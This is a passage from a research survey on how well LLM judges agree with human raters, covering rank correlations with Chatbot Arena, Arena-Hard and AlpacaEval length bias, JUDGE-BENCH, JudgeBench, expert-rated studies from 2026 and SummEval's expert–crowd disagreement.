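In every row, the benchmark is useless for choosing among the four best models. Adding weak models raises the correlation because it is easy to tell that a strong model beats a weak one. AlpacaEval's 38 models probably included many pairs of one strong and one weak model, since its leaderboard ran from GPT-4 Turbo down to models with win rates of 2%.

When Zhao and colleagues added six newer models to their ranking, AlpacaEval's correlation fell to 76%, MT-Bench's rose to 89% and Arena-Hard's dropped to 45%. Changes this large make it hard to treat any of these correlations as a fixed property of a benchmark.

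Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, calculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of models whose Arena ratings differed by less than a chosen amount. They excluded pairs with overlapping confidence intervals because the human votes don't establish which of those models is better. Agreement with the Arena declined sharply as the ratings of the remaining pairs got closer, much as Zheng and colleagues had found for single verdicts.

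### What Arena-Hard adds to a rank correlation

A developer also can't tell from a correlation whether the benchmark can separate two models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, addressed this with Arena-Hard, a set of 500 English prompts selected from 200,000 that Arena visitors had written. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific and requiring problem-solving, and the researchers kept only prompts with at least six. A judge compares each model's answers with those of an early GPT-4, judging each pair in both orders, which costs about $20 per model.

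They proposed three further measures:

- **Separability** is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals on the benchmark don't overlap.
- **Agreement with confidence** gives a pair 1 point if the benchmark and the Arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if the orders differ, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The score is the average over pairs.
- The **Brier score** measures how well the benchmark's confidence matches the Arena's order, and lower is better. A benchmark that gives the truly better model a 90% chance of ranking higher has an error of 0.1² = 0.01, and one that gives it 60% has an error of 0.16. If the order is wrong, the errors are 0.81 and 0.36, so false confidence costs more.

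The results below are for 20 leading models of April 2024, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| | Arena-Hard | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Kendall's tau | 80.0% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The three rank correlations are within four points of one another, but MT-Bench could separate fewer than a quarter of the model pairs. Its ranking was roughly right, though a rerun with other questions could easily have reversed the order of many models ranked next to each other.

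The published agreement scores don't fit the definition above. Every pair that a benchmark fails to separate counts as 0, so its agreement can't be higher than its separability, but Arena-Hard has 90.9% agreement and 87.4% separability. The published scores probably average over only the pairs that the Arena separates, which were 85.8% of the total. MT-Bench could then have scored at most about 26%, which is almost exactly what it did score. Its agreement therefore seems to be low because it failed to separate most pairs, with hardly any confident contradictions of the Arena.

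The correlation also depends on the judge. With the same prompts and models, Li and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 95.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 77.0% for Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% for Llama 3 70B. Arena-Hard's best-known figure, 98.6%, comes from a different comparison, which used the Arena's ranking on hard English prompts and adjusted both rankings for answer length and formatting.

### Right rankings from wrong verdicts

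A judge can rank models exactly as people do and still often disagree with them about individual answers. Suppose a judge recognises which model wrote each answer and always votes for the model with the better reputation. If the reputations are correct, its ranking has a correlation of 1 with the human ranking. But if people prefer the better model's answer on 60% of prompts, the judge is wrong on the other 40%. Because it ignores the quality of each answer, it would be useless for picking the best of several answers or finding a model's mistakes.

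Real judges don't work like this, but a preference for longer answers can have a similar effect. The original AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.94 with the Arena, even though asking a model for more detail could raise its win rate by 14 points. Better models at the time may also have tended to write longer answers, so a judge could get much of the ranking right by favoring length.

Gao and colleagues found that the judges that most often picked the human-preferred answer in individual comparisons did not always rank models best. A developer who wants a judge for single answers therefore has to test it on that task rather than rely on how well it ranks models.

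### Optimising for the judge

A feature such as length predicts quality only until developers optimize for it. If they start training models to write longer answers, length increases without quality, and a judge that relies on length starts to rank the wrong models highly. The earlier correlation can't be used to predict this, because it was measured on models built before the benchmark became a target.

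AlpacaEval's leaderboard shows signs that some models exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. A version of Mistral fine-tuned by Snorkel had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%, with answers nearly twice as long. After controlling for length, the Snorkel model's win rate fell to 30.0% and Claude's rose to 40.4%. The models that dropped the most places were generally open models trained on preference data. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the bias, although it doesn't prove that anyone did so deliberately.

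Length correction can also be gamed. The researchers cut nearly all of one GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the short answers' losses to their length, producing a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Adding a penalty that limits the size of the length effect reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

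Arena-Hard has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 44.5 to 53.5 by asking it for more detail. With their adjustment for style, the same request lowered the score slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. The adjustment accounts for length, headings, bold text and lists, but not for a confident tone or flattery.

Training has a larger effect than prompting. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena conversations. As that share increased, the models' win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

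Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of the test more than any general skill. But MMLU doesn't test how well a model answers users' questions, so the model may also have improved at that. New human votes on the three copies could have distinguished between these explanations. Without those votes, the experiment shows only that a developer with suitable data can more than double the score a judge gives a model while the model's measured knowledge stays about the same.

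### Chatbot Arena as a reference

All these correlations treat the Arena's ranking as correct. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and note that internet users may pay more attention to surface features than to factual accuracy. Arena users also ask about some subjects far more than others. Singh and colleagues report that the 33,000 conversations released by LMSYS include dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

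Singh and colleagues mainly criticize private testing. Companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 such versions on the site before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Even if all the versions are equally good, their scores differ by chance, and the highest is likely to be too high. As a check, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

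The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another, which can't both be right. Arena, the site's operator, replied that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlap. On the usual rating scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, and a 100-point lead means 64%.

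New votes correct a score that was too high by luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits Arena visitors. Arena considers this selection legitimate because it helps companies find their best model. It is legitimate if the goal is to please those visitors, but it makes the ranking weaker evidence of what other people would prefer.

A second dispute, over how much data different companies receive, is partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that fully open-source models took part in 8.9% of the Arena's comparisons, and Arena answered that the figure for open models was 40.9%. Arena's number includes models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data and code are not fully public. Singh and colleagues counted those separately, at 29.7%, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%, compared with Arena's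 40.9%. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of the data.

They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though the site listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions people asked while it was active. If visitors later ask more about coding, newer models are rated on a different mix of questions, and in the researchers' simulation this changed the order of the models. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and to label some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Several of the critics disclose that they work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

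The Arena's broad ordering is still meaningful. Errors of 10 or 20 points hardly affect a correlation across models hundreds of points apart, but they can easily change the order of the top few.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Correlations for newer models are well below the early figures. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a later version of Arena-Hard with 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau with the Arena averaged 0.48, so the two rankings put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 90% for the original Arena-Hard.

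Part of the problem was the anchor, the single model that the benchmark compares all the others with. Tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on the anchor, and o3, the strongest model, was the worst choice. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the other models compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% to 45% advantage with o3 as the anchor would take 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

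But the anchor can't explain most of the disagreement. When the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 compare every pair of models directly, tau was still only 0.495, and the best of their five judges reached 0.514. All five were open models, so a stronger commercial judge might have done better. The Arena's overall ranking also covers easier questions and other languages, so some disagreement may come from the difference in prompts.

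Agreement can vary widely within one benchmark. *Before the Action* (2026), which tests how well models propose hypotheses, compared how the LLM judge Seed 2.0 Pro and human experts ranked 16 models. Kendall's tau was 0.97 for financial analysis and 0.53 for biomedical science. Ignoring ties, this means the judge and the experts ordered about 2 of the 120 model pairs differently in finance and about 28 in biomedicine. In biomedicine they agreed on the top three models, and the largest differences were among lower-ranked models, one of which moved nine places.

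The most recent comparison uses current models on long tasks. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted their own data and chose between two complete analyses by different models. Three LLM judges then assessed 500 of these pairs, covering 12 models. The judges agreed with the users' votes at nearly the same rate (66.2% to 67.2%), but the Spearman correlation between each judge's ranking of the models and the users' ranking was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.538 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model appeared in only about 83 comparisons on average, so chance may explain some of the disagreement with the users' ranking and some of the differences between judges.

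More data would not remove all of the disagreement, because users and judges favoured different things. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges more often preferred analyses that had used more tools. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct one in 40.5% of these cases and the judges in 68% to 78%. The judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so an independent statistician would have to check the 37 pairs to establish whether the users had overlooked real errors.

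## How agreement varies by task and by quality judged

How closely an LLM judge agrees with people depends heavily on what it judges. The widest comparison is by Bavaresco and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and published in 2025. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, combines 20 existing human-annotated datasets with over 70,000 items in total. The datasets range in size from 52 machine-written recipes to almost 20,000 translations from Chinese, and all are in English or involve translation to or from English.

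### Twenty datasets and eleven models

The researchers gave 11 models the same instructions as the human raters. When those instructions were unavailable, the researchers wrote a prompt based on the description in the dataset's original paper. They also told the models which answers to choose from and asked them not to explain their choice.

GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 on datasets with categories and a Spearman's rho of 0.50 on datasets with graded scores. The open model Llama-3.1-70B matched it on categories and reached 0.43 on graded scores. Agreement varied very widely around these averages, as these results for GPT-4o show.

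| What the judge assessed | Statistic | GPT-4o | One human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction, ordinary pairs | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Which answer follows the instruction, misleading pairs | kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a logical argument is sound | kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Severity of medical questions and risk of the answers | kappa | 0.01 | – |
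| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Reasoning on school mathematics problems | rho | 0.82 | – |
| Recipes | rho | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (Newsroom) | rho | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replies in casual conversation (Persona Chat) | rho | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The last column shows how well a single rater agreed with all raters' pooled ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues use it as an estimated upper bound, but GPT-4o exceeded it on recipes. A judge can do this when its ratings are more consistent than a typical rater's.

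Disagreement among the human raters explains only some of the low scores. The raters agreed perfectly on which logical arguments were sound, yet GPT-4o's kappa with them was 0.42, and the open model Mixtral-8x22B's was 0.02.

The two rows on following instructions come from LLMBar, a set of 419 items, each with an instruction and two answers, only one of which does what the instruction asks. In the adversarial part, researchers wrote the wrong answers to fool LLM judges. If the right answer came first half the time, GPT-4o's kappas mean that it chose correctly in about 92% of ordinary pairs and 79% of adversarial ones. The small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from a kappa of 0.57 to −0.18, or from about 79% correct to 41%, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently relied on features that usually accompany a good answer but more often accompanied the wrong one in the adversarial pairs.

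Agreement also varied with the quality being judged. All the models' ratings correlated weakly with human ratings of how engaging a reply was. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on verbosity and on whether a reply was plausible in a conversation, while two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. A developer therefore can't assume that the best judge of one quality will also be the best judge of another.

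Some of the low correlations in JUDGE-BENCH may be due to its bare prompts. On replies from Topical-Chat, GPT-4o's rho was 0.26, while G-Eval reported 0.588 for the older GPT-4. The two studies also rated somewhat different qualities, and G-Eval averaged 20 scores per text, while JUDGE-BENCH used a single answer.

### Refusals and negative scores

Bavaresco and colleagues replaced refusals and other unusable replies with random answers, which pulls kappa and correlations toward zero. If 20% of a judge's answers are random, its score falls by roughly 20%. On SummEval, GPT-4o gave a usable answer 87% of the time and had a rho of 0.35. Without the substitutions, its rho would have been around 0.35 / 0.87 = 0.40, still below the 0.54 of Mixtral-8x22B, which answered every time.

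Refusals were most common on Medical-safety, a set of 3,701 medical questions from an online forum, with answers by people and machines. GPT-4o gave a usable answer in only 35% of cases, often offering explanations or help instead of a label. But refusals don't explain its kappa of 0.01, because correcting for them in the same way raises it only to about 0.03. Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral-7B gave usable answers 96% to 100% of the time, and each had a kappa of −0.03. Since every model scored near zero, the problem may be the prompt or the labels, but the study doesn't test this.

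The negative values on DICES, a dataset on the safety of chatbot replies, have a different cause, since nearly all the answers were usable. The models could answer "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Unsure", and they avoided "Safe". A negative kappa means that they matched the human labels less often than expected by chance. This could happen if, for example, they answered "Unsure" on the replies that people found unsafe and "Unsafe" on more harmless ones. Excessive caution alone wouldn't produce a negative kappa, because a judge that called every reply unsafe would score 0.

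The crowdworkers also disagreed a great deal about these conversations. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.15, so no judge could have scored well, but GPT-4o's score of −0.24 was still far below a single rater's 0.27.

Medical-safety and DICES account for 4 of the 17 results in GPT-4o's average kappa. Without them, the average would be 0.42 instead of 0.28. Neither figure is a good estimate for a task outside the collection.

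Judges fail on only some safety tasks. On ToxicChat, which covers toxic messages from users and attempts to get around a chatbot's rules, GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.49. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* concludes that judges are better suited to detecting clear surface signals of danger than to assessing behaviour that depends on context. That study identified where verdicts are unstable by comparing judges with each other, not with people, so it doesn't show which verdicts are right.

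### Step-by-step prompts and human-written text

Bavaresco and colleagues also tested nine models with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask the model to reason step by step before answering. Agreement with human judges improved on some datasets and worsened on others. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation on English–German translations rose from 0.08 to 0.18, while Llama-3.1-70B's kappa on the expert-labelled part of DICES fell from −0.13 to −0.26. The larger model's kappa on DICES was −0.22 when it was given six examples and −0.36 when the prompt explained the idea of safety in more detail.

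*AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on tasks where a model has to call software tools, also found that chain-of-thought prompts had a negligible effect. But structured scoring criteria improved the judges' alignment by up to 6.5 percentage points, though not for every combination of judge and tested model.

All the models in JUDGE-BENCH agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues link this to earlier findings that LLMs are biased toward their own output, but that explanation has two problems. The human-written datasets cover different tasks from the machine-written ones, such as judging grammar or whether a reply is plausible in a conversation, and these tasks may be easier. Also, overrating all machine-written texts by the same amount wouldn't lower a judge's correlation with people on those texts. A fair test would need human and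 machine texts written for the same task.

### Tasks with a correct answer

Many of the qualities in JUDGE-BENCH are matters of opinion. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used a separate benchmark with a similar name, *JudgeBench*, to test judges only on questions with a correct answer. They argue that a judge should first check whether an answer does what the user asked, then whether it is correct, and then its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better answer than "1+1=2" because it at least addresses the question.

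To build difficult pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because one model wrote both, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. Of the 350 pairs, 154 cover academic knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and Tan and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts and ties in both orders as wrong. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first, and 50.9% with a plain prompt. Under this rule, a judge that chose at random each time would pick the correct answer in both orders for only 25% of the pairs, so the test is harder than Tan and colleagues imply when they call this result little better than random guessing. A judge would score about 50% if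 it guessed once per pair and picked the same answer in both orders.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high, the best result in the study. Extra reasoning helps when the judge has to work something out, but step-by-step prompts brought no consistent gain across JUDGE-BENCH's more varied tasks.

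Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher still, at over 95%, in the tests by Norman and colleagues described earlier. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, since GPT-4o did ten points better in the newer tests than in the original study, probably because Norman and colleagues scored verdicts from a single order. But judges have still improved, since GPT-4o trailed the newest ones by about 30 points under the same conditions.

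A 2026 judge with a near-perfect score on JudgeBench could still miss many of its own mistakes or those of equally strong models, because all the benchmark's wrong answers come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. When Tan and colleagues built 270 new pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell to 44.8%, from 64.3% on the GPT-4o pairs. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's pairs, slightly lower than on its own.

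Judging whether an answer is correct takes much the same ability as finding the answer. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3%. Within individual subjects, the two scores can differ more. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75.0% against 58.9%), and Claude was much worse at judging code than at writing it (64.3% against 88.1%). The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, but all four models in this comparison were better at writing code than at judging it.

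### Predicting preferences and finding errors

A judge can agree with human preferences and still be poor at finding errors, because people miss errors too. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers. In 90 pairs the better answer is obvious, and two judges agree with the human votes equally often. In the other 10, the more polished answer contains a subtle mistake, and people choose it in 7 of them. A judge that catches every mistake agrees with only 3 of those votes, while one that misses them all agrees with 7, so the worse judge's overall agreement is four percentage points higher.

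This helps explain why judges with nearly equal agreement on MT-Bench can differ so much on JudgeBench. It also means higher agreement with ordinary users isn't always an improvement. The second judge in the example is better for predicting which answer customers will choose, but it would be a bad choice for checking medical advice or computer code.

*AgentJudgeBench* found the same split on tool-calling tasks, where a program can check the answer. When the judges could see the correct answer, QwQ-32B agreed best with the program, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed best with people. Seeing the correct answer made two strong judges worse, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect that these judges followed the reference too rigidly.

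Training on preferences doesn't reliably teach a judge to find errors. PandaLM, an early model trained for judging, scored 13.1% on JudgeBench, below the 25% expected from tossing a coin. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that the company Skywork later trained to score answers reached 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for the model without special training, and came close to the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Expert work in 2026

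Most of the models in JUDGE-BENCH are now more than two years old, and few of its tasks require professional knowledge. Several studies compare newer judges with experts, and some report close agreement. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests AI systems on legal research. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) covers teaching English as a second language, including lesson planning and feedback to students. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts checked the LLM judges' scores. *GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can explain how groups reach decisions, such as one that every member privately opposes.

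| Study | What the judge assessed | Sample | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Legal Research Bench* | Pass or fail on separate criteria | 308 comparisons | kappa 0.705 | – |
| Edgell and colleagues | Pass or fail on separate criteria | 326 criteria | kappa 0.746 | alpha 0.362 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Validity | 135 submissions | kappa 0.82 | kappa 0.82 to 0.91 |
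| Tang and colleagues | Explanations, scored from 0 to 100 | 100 responses | Pearson's r 0.76 | – |

The judges in the first two rows were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5 graded the explanations of group behaviour. These judges had fairly specific questions to answer. In *L2-Bench*, Claude saw one criterion at a time, along with an expert's model answer, and only had to decide whether the response met that criterion. GPT-5 also had an expert's reference answer and mostly had to compare two explanations, which is easier than deciding from scratch what a good one would contain.

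In *L2-Bench*, the judge's kappa is twice as high as the alpha for the teachers' agreement with each other, but Edgell and colleagues warn against comparing the two. Claude's verdicts were compared with the teachers' majority vote, which removes much of the individual teachers' noise, while alpha compares teachers one to one. The teachers gave the same verdict 89.8% of the time, but alpha is low because they must have passed about nine in ten criteria, which makes chance agreement high. Claude matched the majority 92.3% of the time, which may slightly overstate its agreement because the researchers chose Claude and its prompt from nine combinations partly for their accuracy on the teachers' ratings.

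Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. In *Legal Research Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on the full set, 0.726 against 0.715 for GPT-5.4. But Gemini wrongly failed about three times as many criteria as it wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 because an answer must pass every criterion to succeed, so a judge that is consistently too strict would reject many good answers.

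Agreement was much weaker in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), which asked for a broader judgment. GPT-5.4 received the facts of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had to reason about whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges compared its reasoning with the Court's. They assessed 30 pairs of answers covering 22 cases, and scored from 1 to 5 how thoroughly each answer dealt with the four steps of the legal test.

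The Spearman correlation between each LLM judge's scores and the students' average scores was 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges are consistent but can't replace people.

The students' low agreement makes that conclusion less certain. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three students' scores has a reliability of about (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) = 0.23. Even a judge that scored every answer exactly at its true quality would be expected to correlate at only about √0.23 = 0.48 with that average. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is about two thirds of that. The students' scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, which lowers both their alpha and the judges'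 correlations.

The LLM judges still seem to have looked for different things than the students did. The students saw the most serious weaknesses in the final step, which asks whether a restriction was necessary in a democratic society. For two of the three prompts given to GPT-5.4, the judges gave their lowest scores to the step before it. In a case about photocopies sent to a prisoner, GPT-5.4 missed a point that the Court accepted, that checking large numbers of them would overburden the prison's staff. The students and the judges ranked the three prompts in the same order by the quality of reasoning they produced.

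*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) also studied cases from the same court, but its sample was too small to be conclusive. It compared Llama, Mixtral and Gemma models with one legal expert on 30 documents. Agreement was at best fair, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, and the confidence intervals were too wide for the researchers to rely on these kappas.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) provides better evidence that judges can share a mistaken standard. In that study, experts and two LLM judges assessed AI-written literature reviews. The experts agreed with each other 86.1% of the time on overall usefulness, so their ratings weren't mostly noise. The judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those where they matched the experts poorly. The researchers suspect that both judges favoured fluent, well-formatted reviews and paid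 too little attention to whether the cited papers supported the claims.

### Surface qualities and substance

LLM judges sometimes do well on substance as well as style, so the evidence on individual qualities is more mixed than these studies might suggest. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty and importance. GPT-6 Astra's average correlation with the experts was 0.59, compared with 0.57 between experts. It agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness, which was also the quality the experts found hardest to agree on. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B averaged only 0.43, so the choice of model matters a great deal on this task.

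*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) also reports that an LLM judge agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. GPT-5.5 matched 68% of 50 expert votes on ten pairs of research reports, while two experts agreed 58% of the time. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may have no advantage.

In the air traffic study by Ghazanfari and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was the judge and the expert's ratings weren't blind. Of the separate criteria, the judge and the expert agreed most on whether a radio message was operationally correct, with a Spearman's rho of 0.63. They also ranked the nine tested models similarly, with a rho of 0.86.

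In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed with experts far more closely than crowdworkers did on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries, but their agreement with experts on fluency was negative. Both models gave much lower fluency scores than the experts did, and alpha, the measure of agreement, falls when raters' average scores differ.

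The researchers then trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the experts' scores from the judges' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads a text). On fluency, the probes reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60. The activations evidently contained much of the information that the experts used, but the judges didn't turn it into the same scores. A developer could correct for this without a stronger model, but would need expert ratings to train the probe.

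## Which humans the judge is compared with, and how far they agree

Each of SummEval's 1,600 summaries has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers, and most studies use the experts' average. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Diya Narayanan compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with both groups. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores, depending on the quality being rated, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

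| Pearson's r | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One expert and the other two | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.794 | 0.595 |
| One crowdworker and the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

The crowdworkers' scores correlated with each other at over 0.6, which random scores would not do. Fabbri and colleagues had hired people with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97% or more, and paid them about $12 an hour. Agreement among the crowdworkers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49) was higher than among the experts before they revised their scores (0.41).

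Weakness in the judge can't explain the gap either. The experts' average scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores about as badly as the judge's scores did. Narayanan also tested six versions of the model, the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. From smallest to largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

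The crowdworkers' overall scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the experts' overall scores. Fabbri and colleagues had suggested that crowdworkers let their overall impression of a summary influence all four scores, but if that were the main problem, the two groups' overall scores should still match. The crowdworkers also did not simply reward length, which had a correlation of at most 0.09 with their scores.

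### What the crowdworkers agreed on

Narayanan then calculated how much of the variance in each group's scores depended on which of the 16 systems wrote the summary. The share was 18% to 34% for the experts and about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings are therefore useless for ranking these systems, which is SummEval's main use. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found in the same data that experts agreed with one another on the ranking of systems for relevance much more than crowdworkers did.

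The source article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Narayanan concludes that crowdworkers responded to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. This can explain only a small part of what the crowdworkers agreed on. Narayanan estimates that about 83% of the variance in the crowd's average scores reflects real agreement among them. Article and system together account for at most 17%, so about two thirds of the variance comes from differences between individual summaries that the crowdworkers agreed on and the experts apparently didn't see.

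One possible cause is an error in the data. If someone had attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other and their scores would still vary by article. But the scores would have almost no relation to the system, the summary's length or the experts' scores, which is the pattern Narayanan found. There is no direct evidence of this. Narayanan reproduced the published alphas, but that check can't detect such an error because alpha is the same whichever summary a set of ratings is attached to. Fabbri and colleagues also found a correlation near zero between crowdworkers and experts in 2020, so any mix-up must have been in the original data. Rereading a few dozen summaries with very high or very low crowd scores should show whether the scores fit the texts.

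Narayanan does not identify the cause and warns against concluding that crowdworkers do poor work. Both groups had the same instructions, but only the experts had a second round, so the groups differed in procedure as well as expertise. The study also covers only one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template.

This comparison is hard to repeat elsewhere. Narayanan checked 13 collections that researchers use to validate judges, and only SummEval had everything needed to compare two groups of raters on single texts from several systems. Most of the others had only one group or had published merged labels. Narayanan cites a precedent from machine translation, where Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that professional translators ranked translation systems very differently from crowdworkers, and that some automatic metrics matched the professionals better.

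### JUDGE-BENCH's opposite result

On the graded ratings in JUDGE-BENCH, Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model correlated more closely with non-experts than with experts. They speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features, which language models also pick up easily, while experts apply stricter criteria.

GPT-4o's correlations with human ratings average 0.65 on the three datasets marked as non-expert and 0.45 on the ten sets of results marked as expert. The difference may have more to do with the tasks than with the raters. Non-experts rated the plausibility of replies in a conversation and the quality of news summaries, while experts rated translations, reasoning and the replies of dialogue systems. The expert average includes two translation sets from 2023 on which no model did well, and the correlations might have been just as low if non-experts had rated those translations.

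DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations, allows a fairer comparison because experts and crowdworkers judged the safety of the same replies. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowdworkers, and Gemini 1.5's was −0.03 and −0.02. Mixtral-8x22B agreed slightly less with the experts, and Llama-3.1-70B slightly less with the crowdworkers. The closer agreement with non-experts therefore disappeared on shared items, but agreement was so poor that this is weak evidence about judges that do agree with humans.

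Both studies can therefore be right. Judges may do better on the kinds of tasks researchers give to non-experts, yet agree more with experts when both groups rate the same summaries. It is unclear how often judges agree more with experts than with non-experts on other tasks, and why SummEval's crowdworkers agreed so well on scores that nothing else predicts.

### The human ceiling

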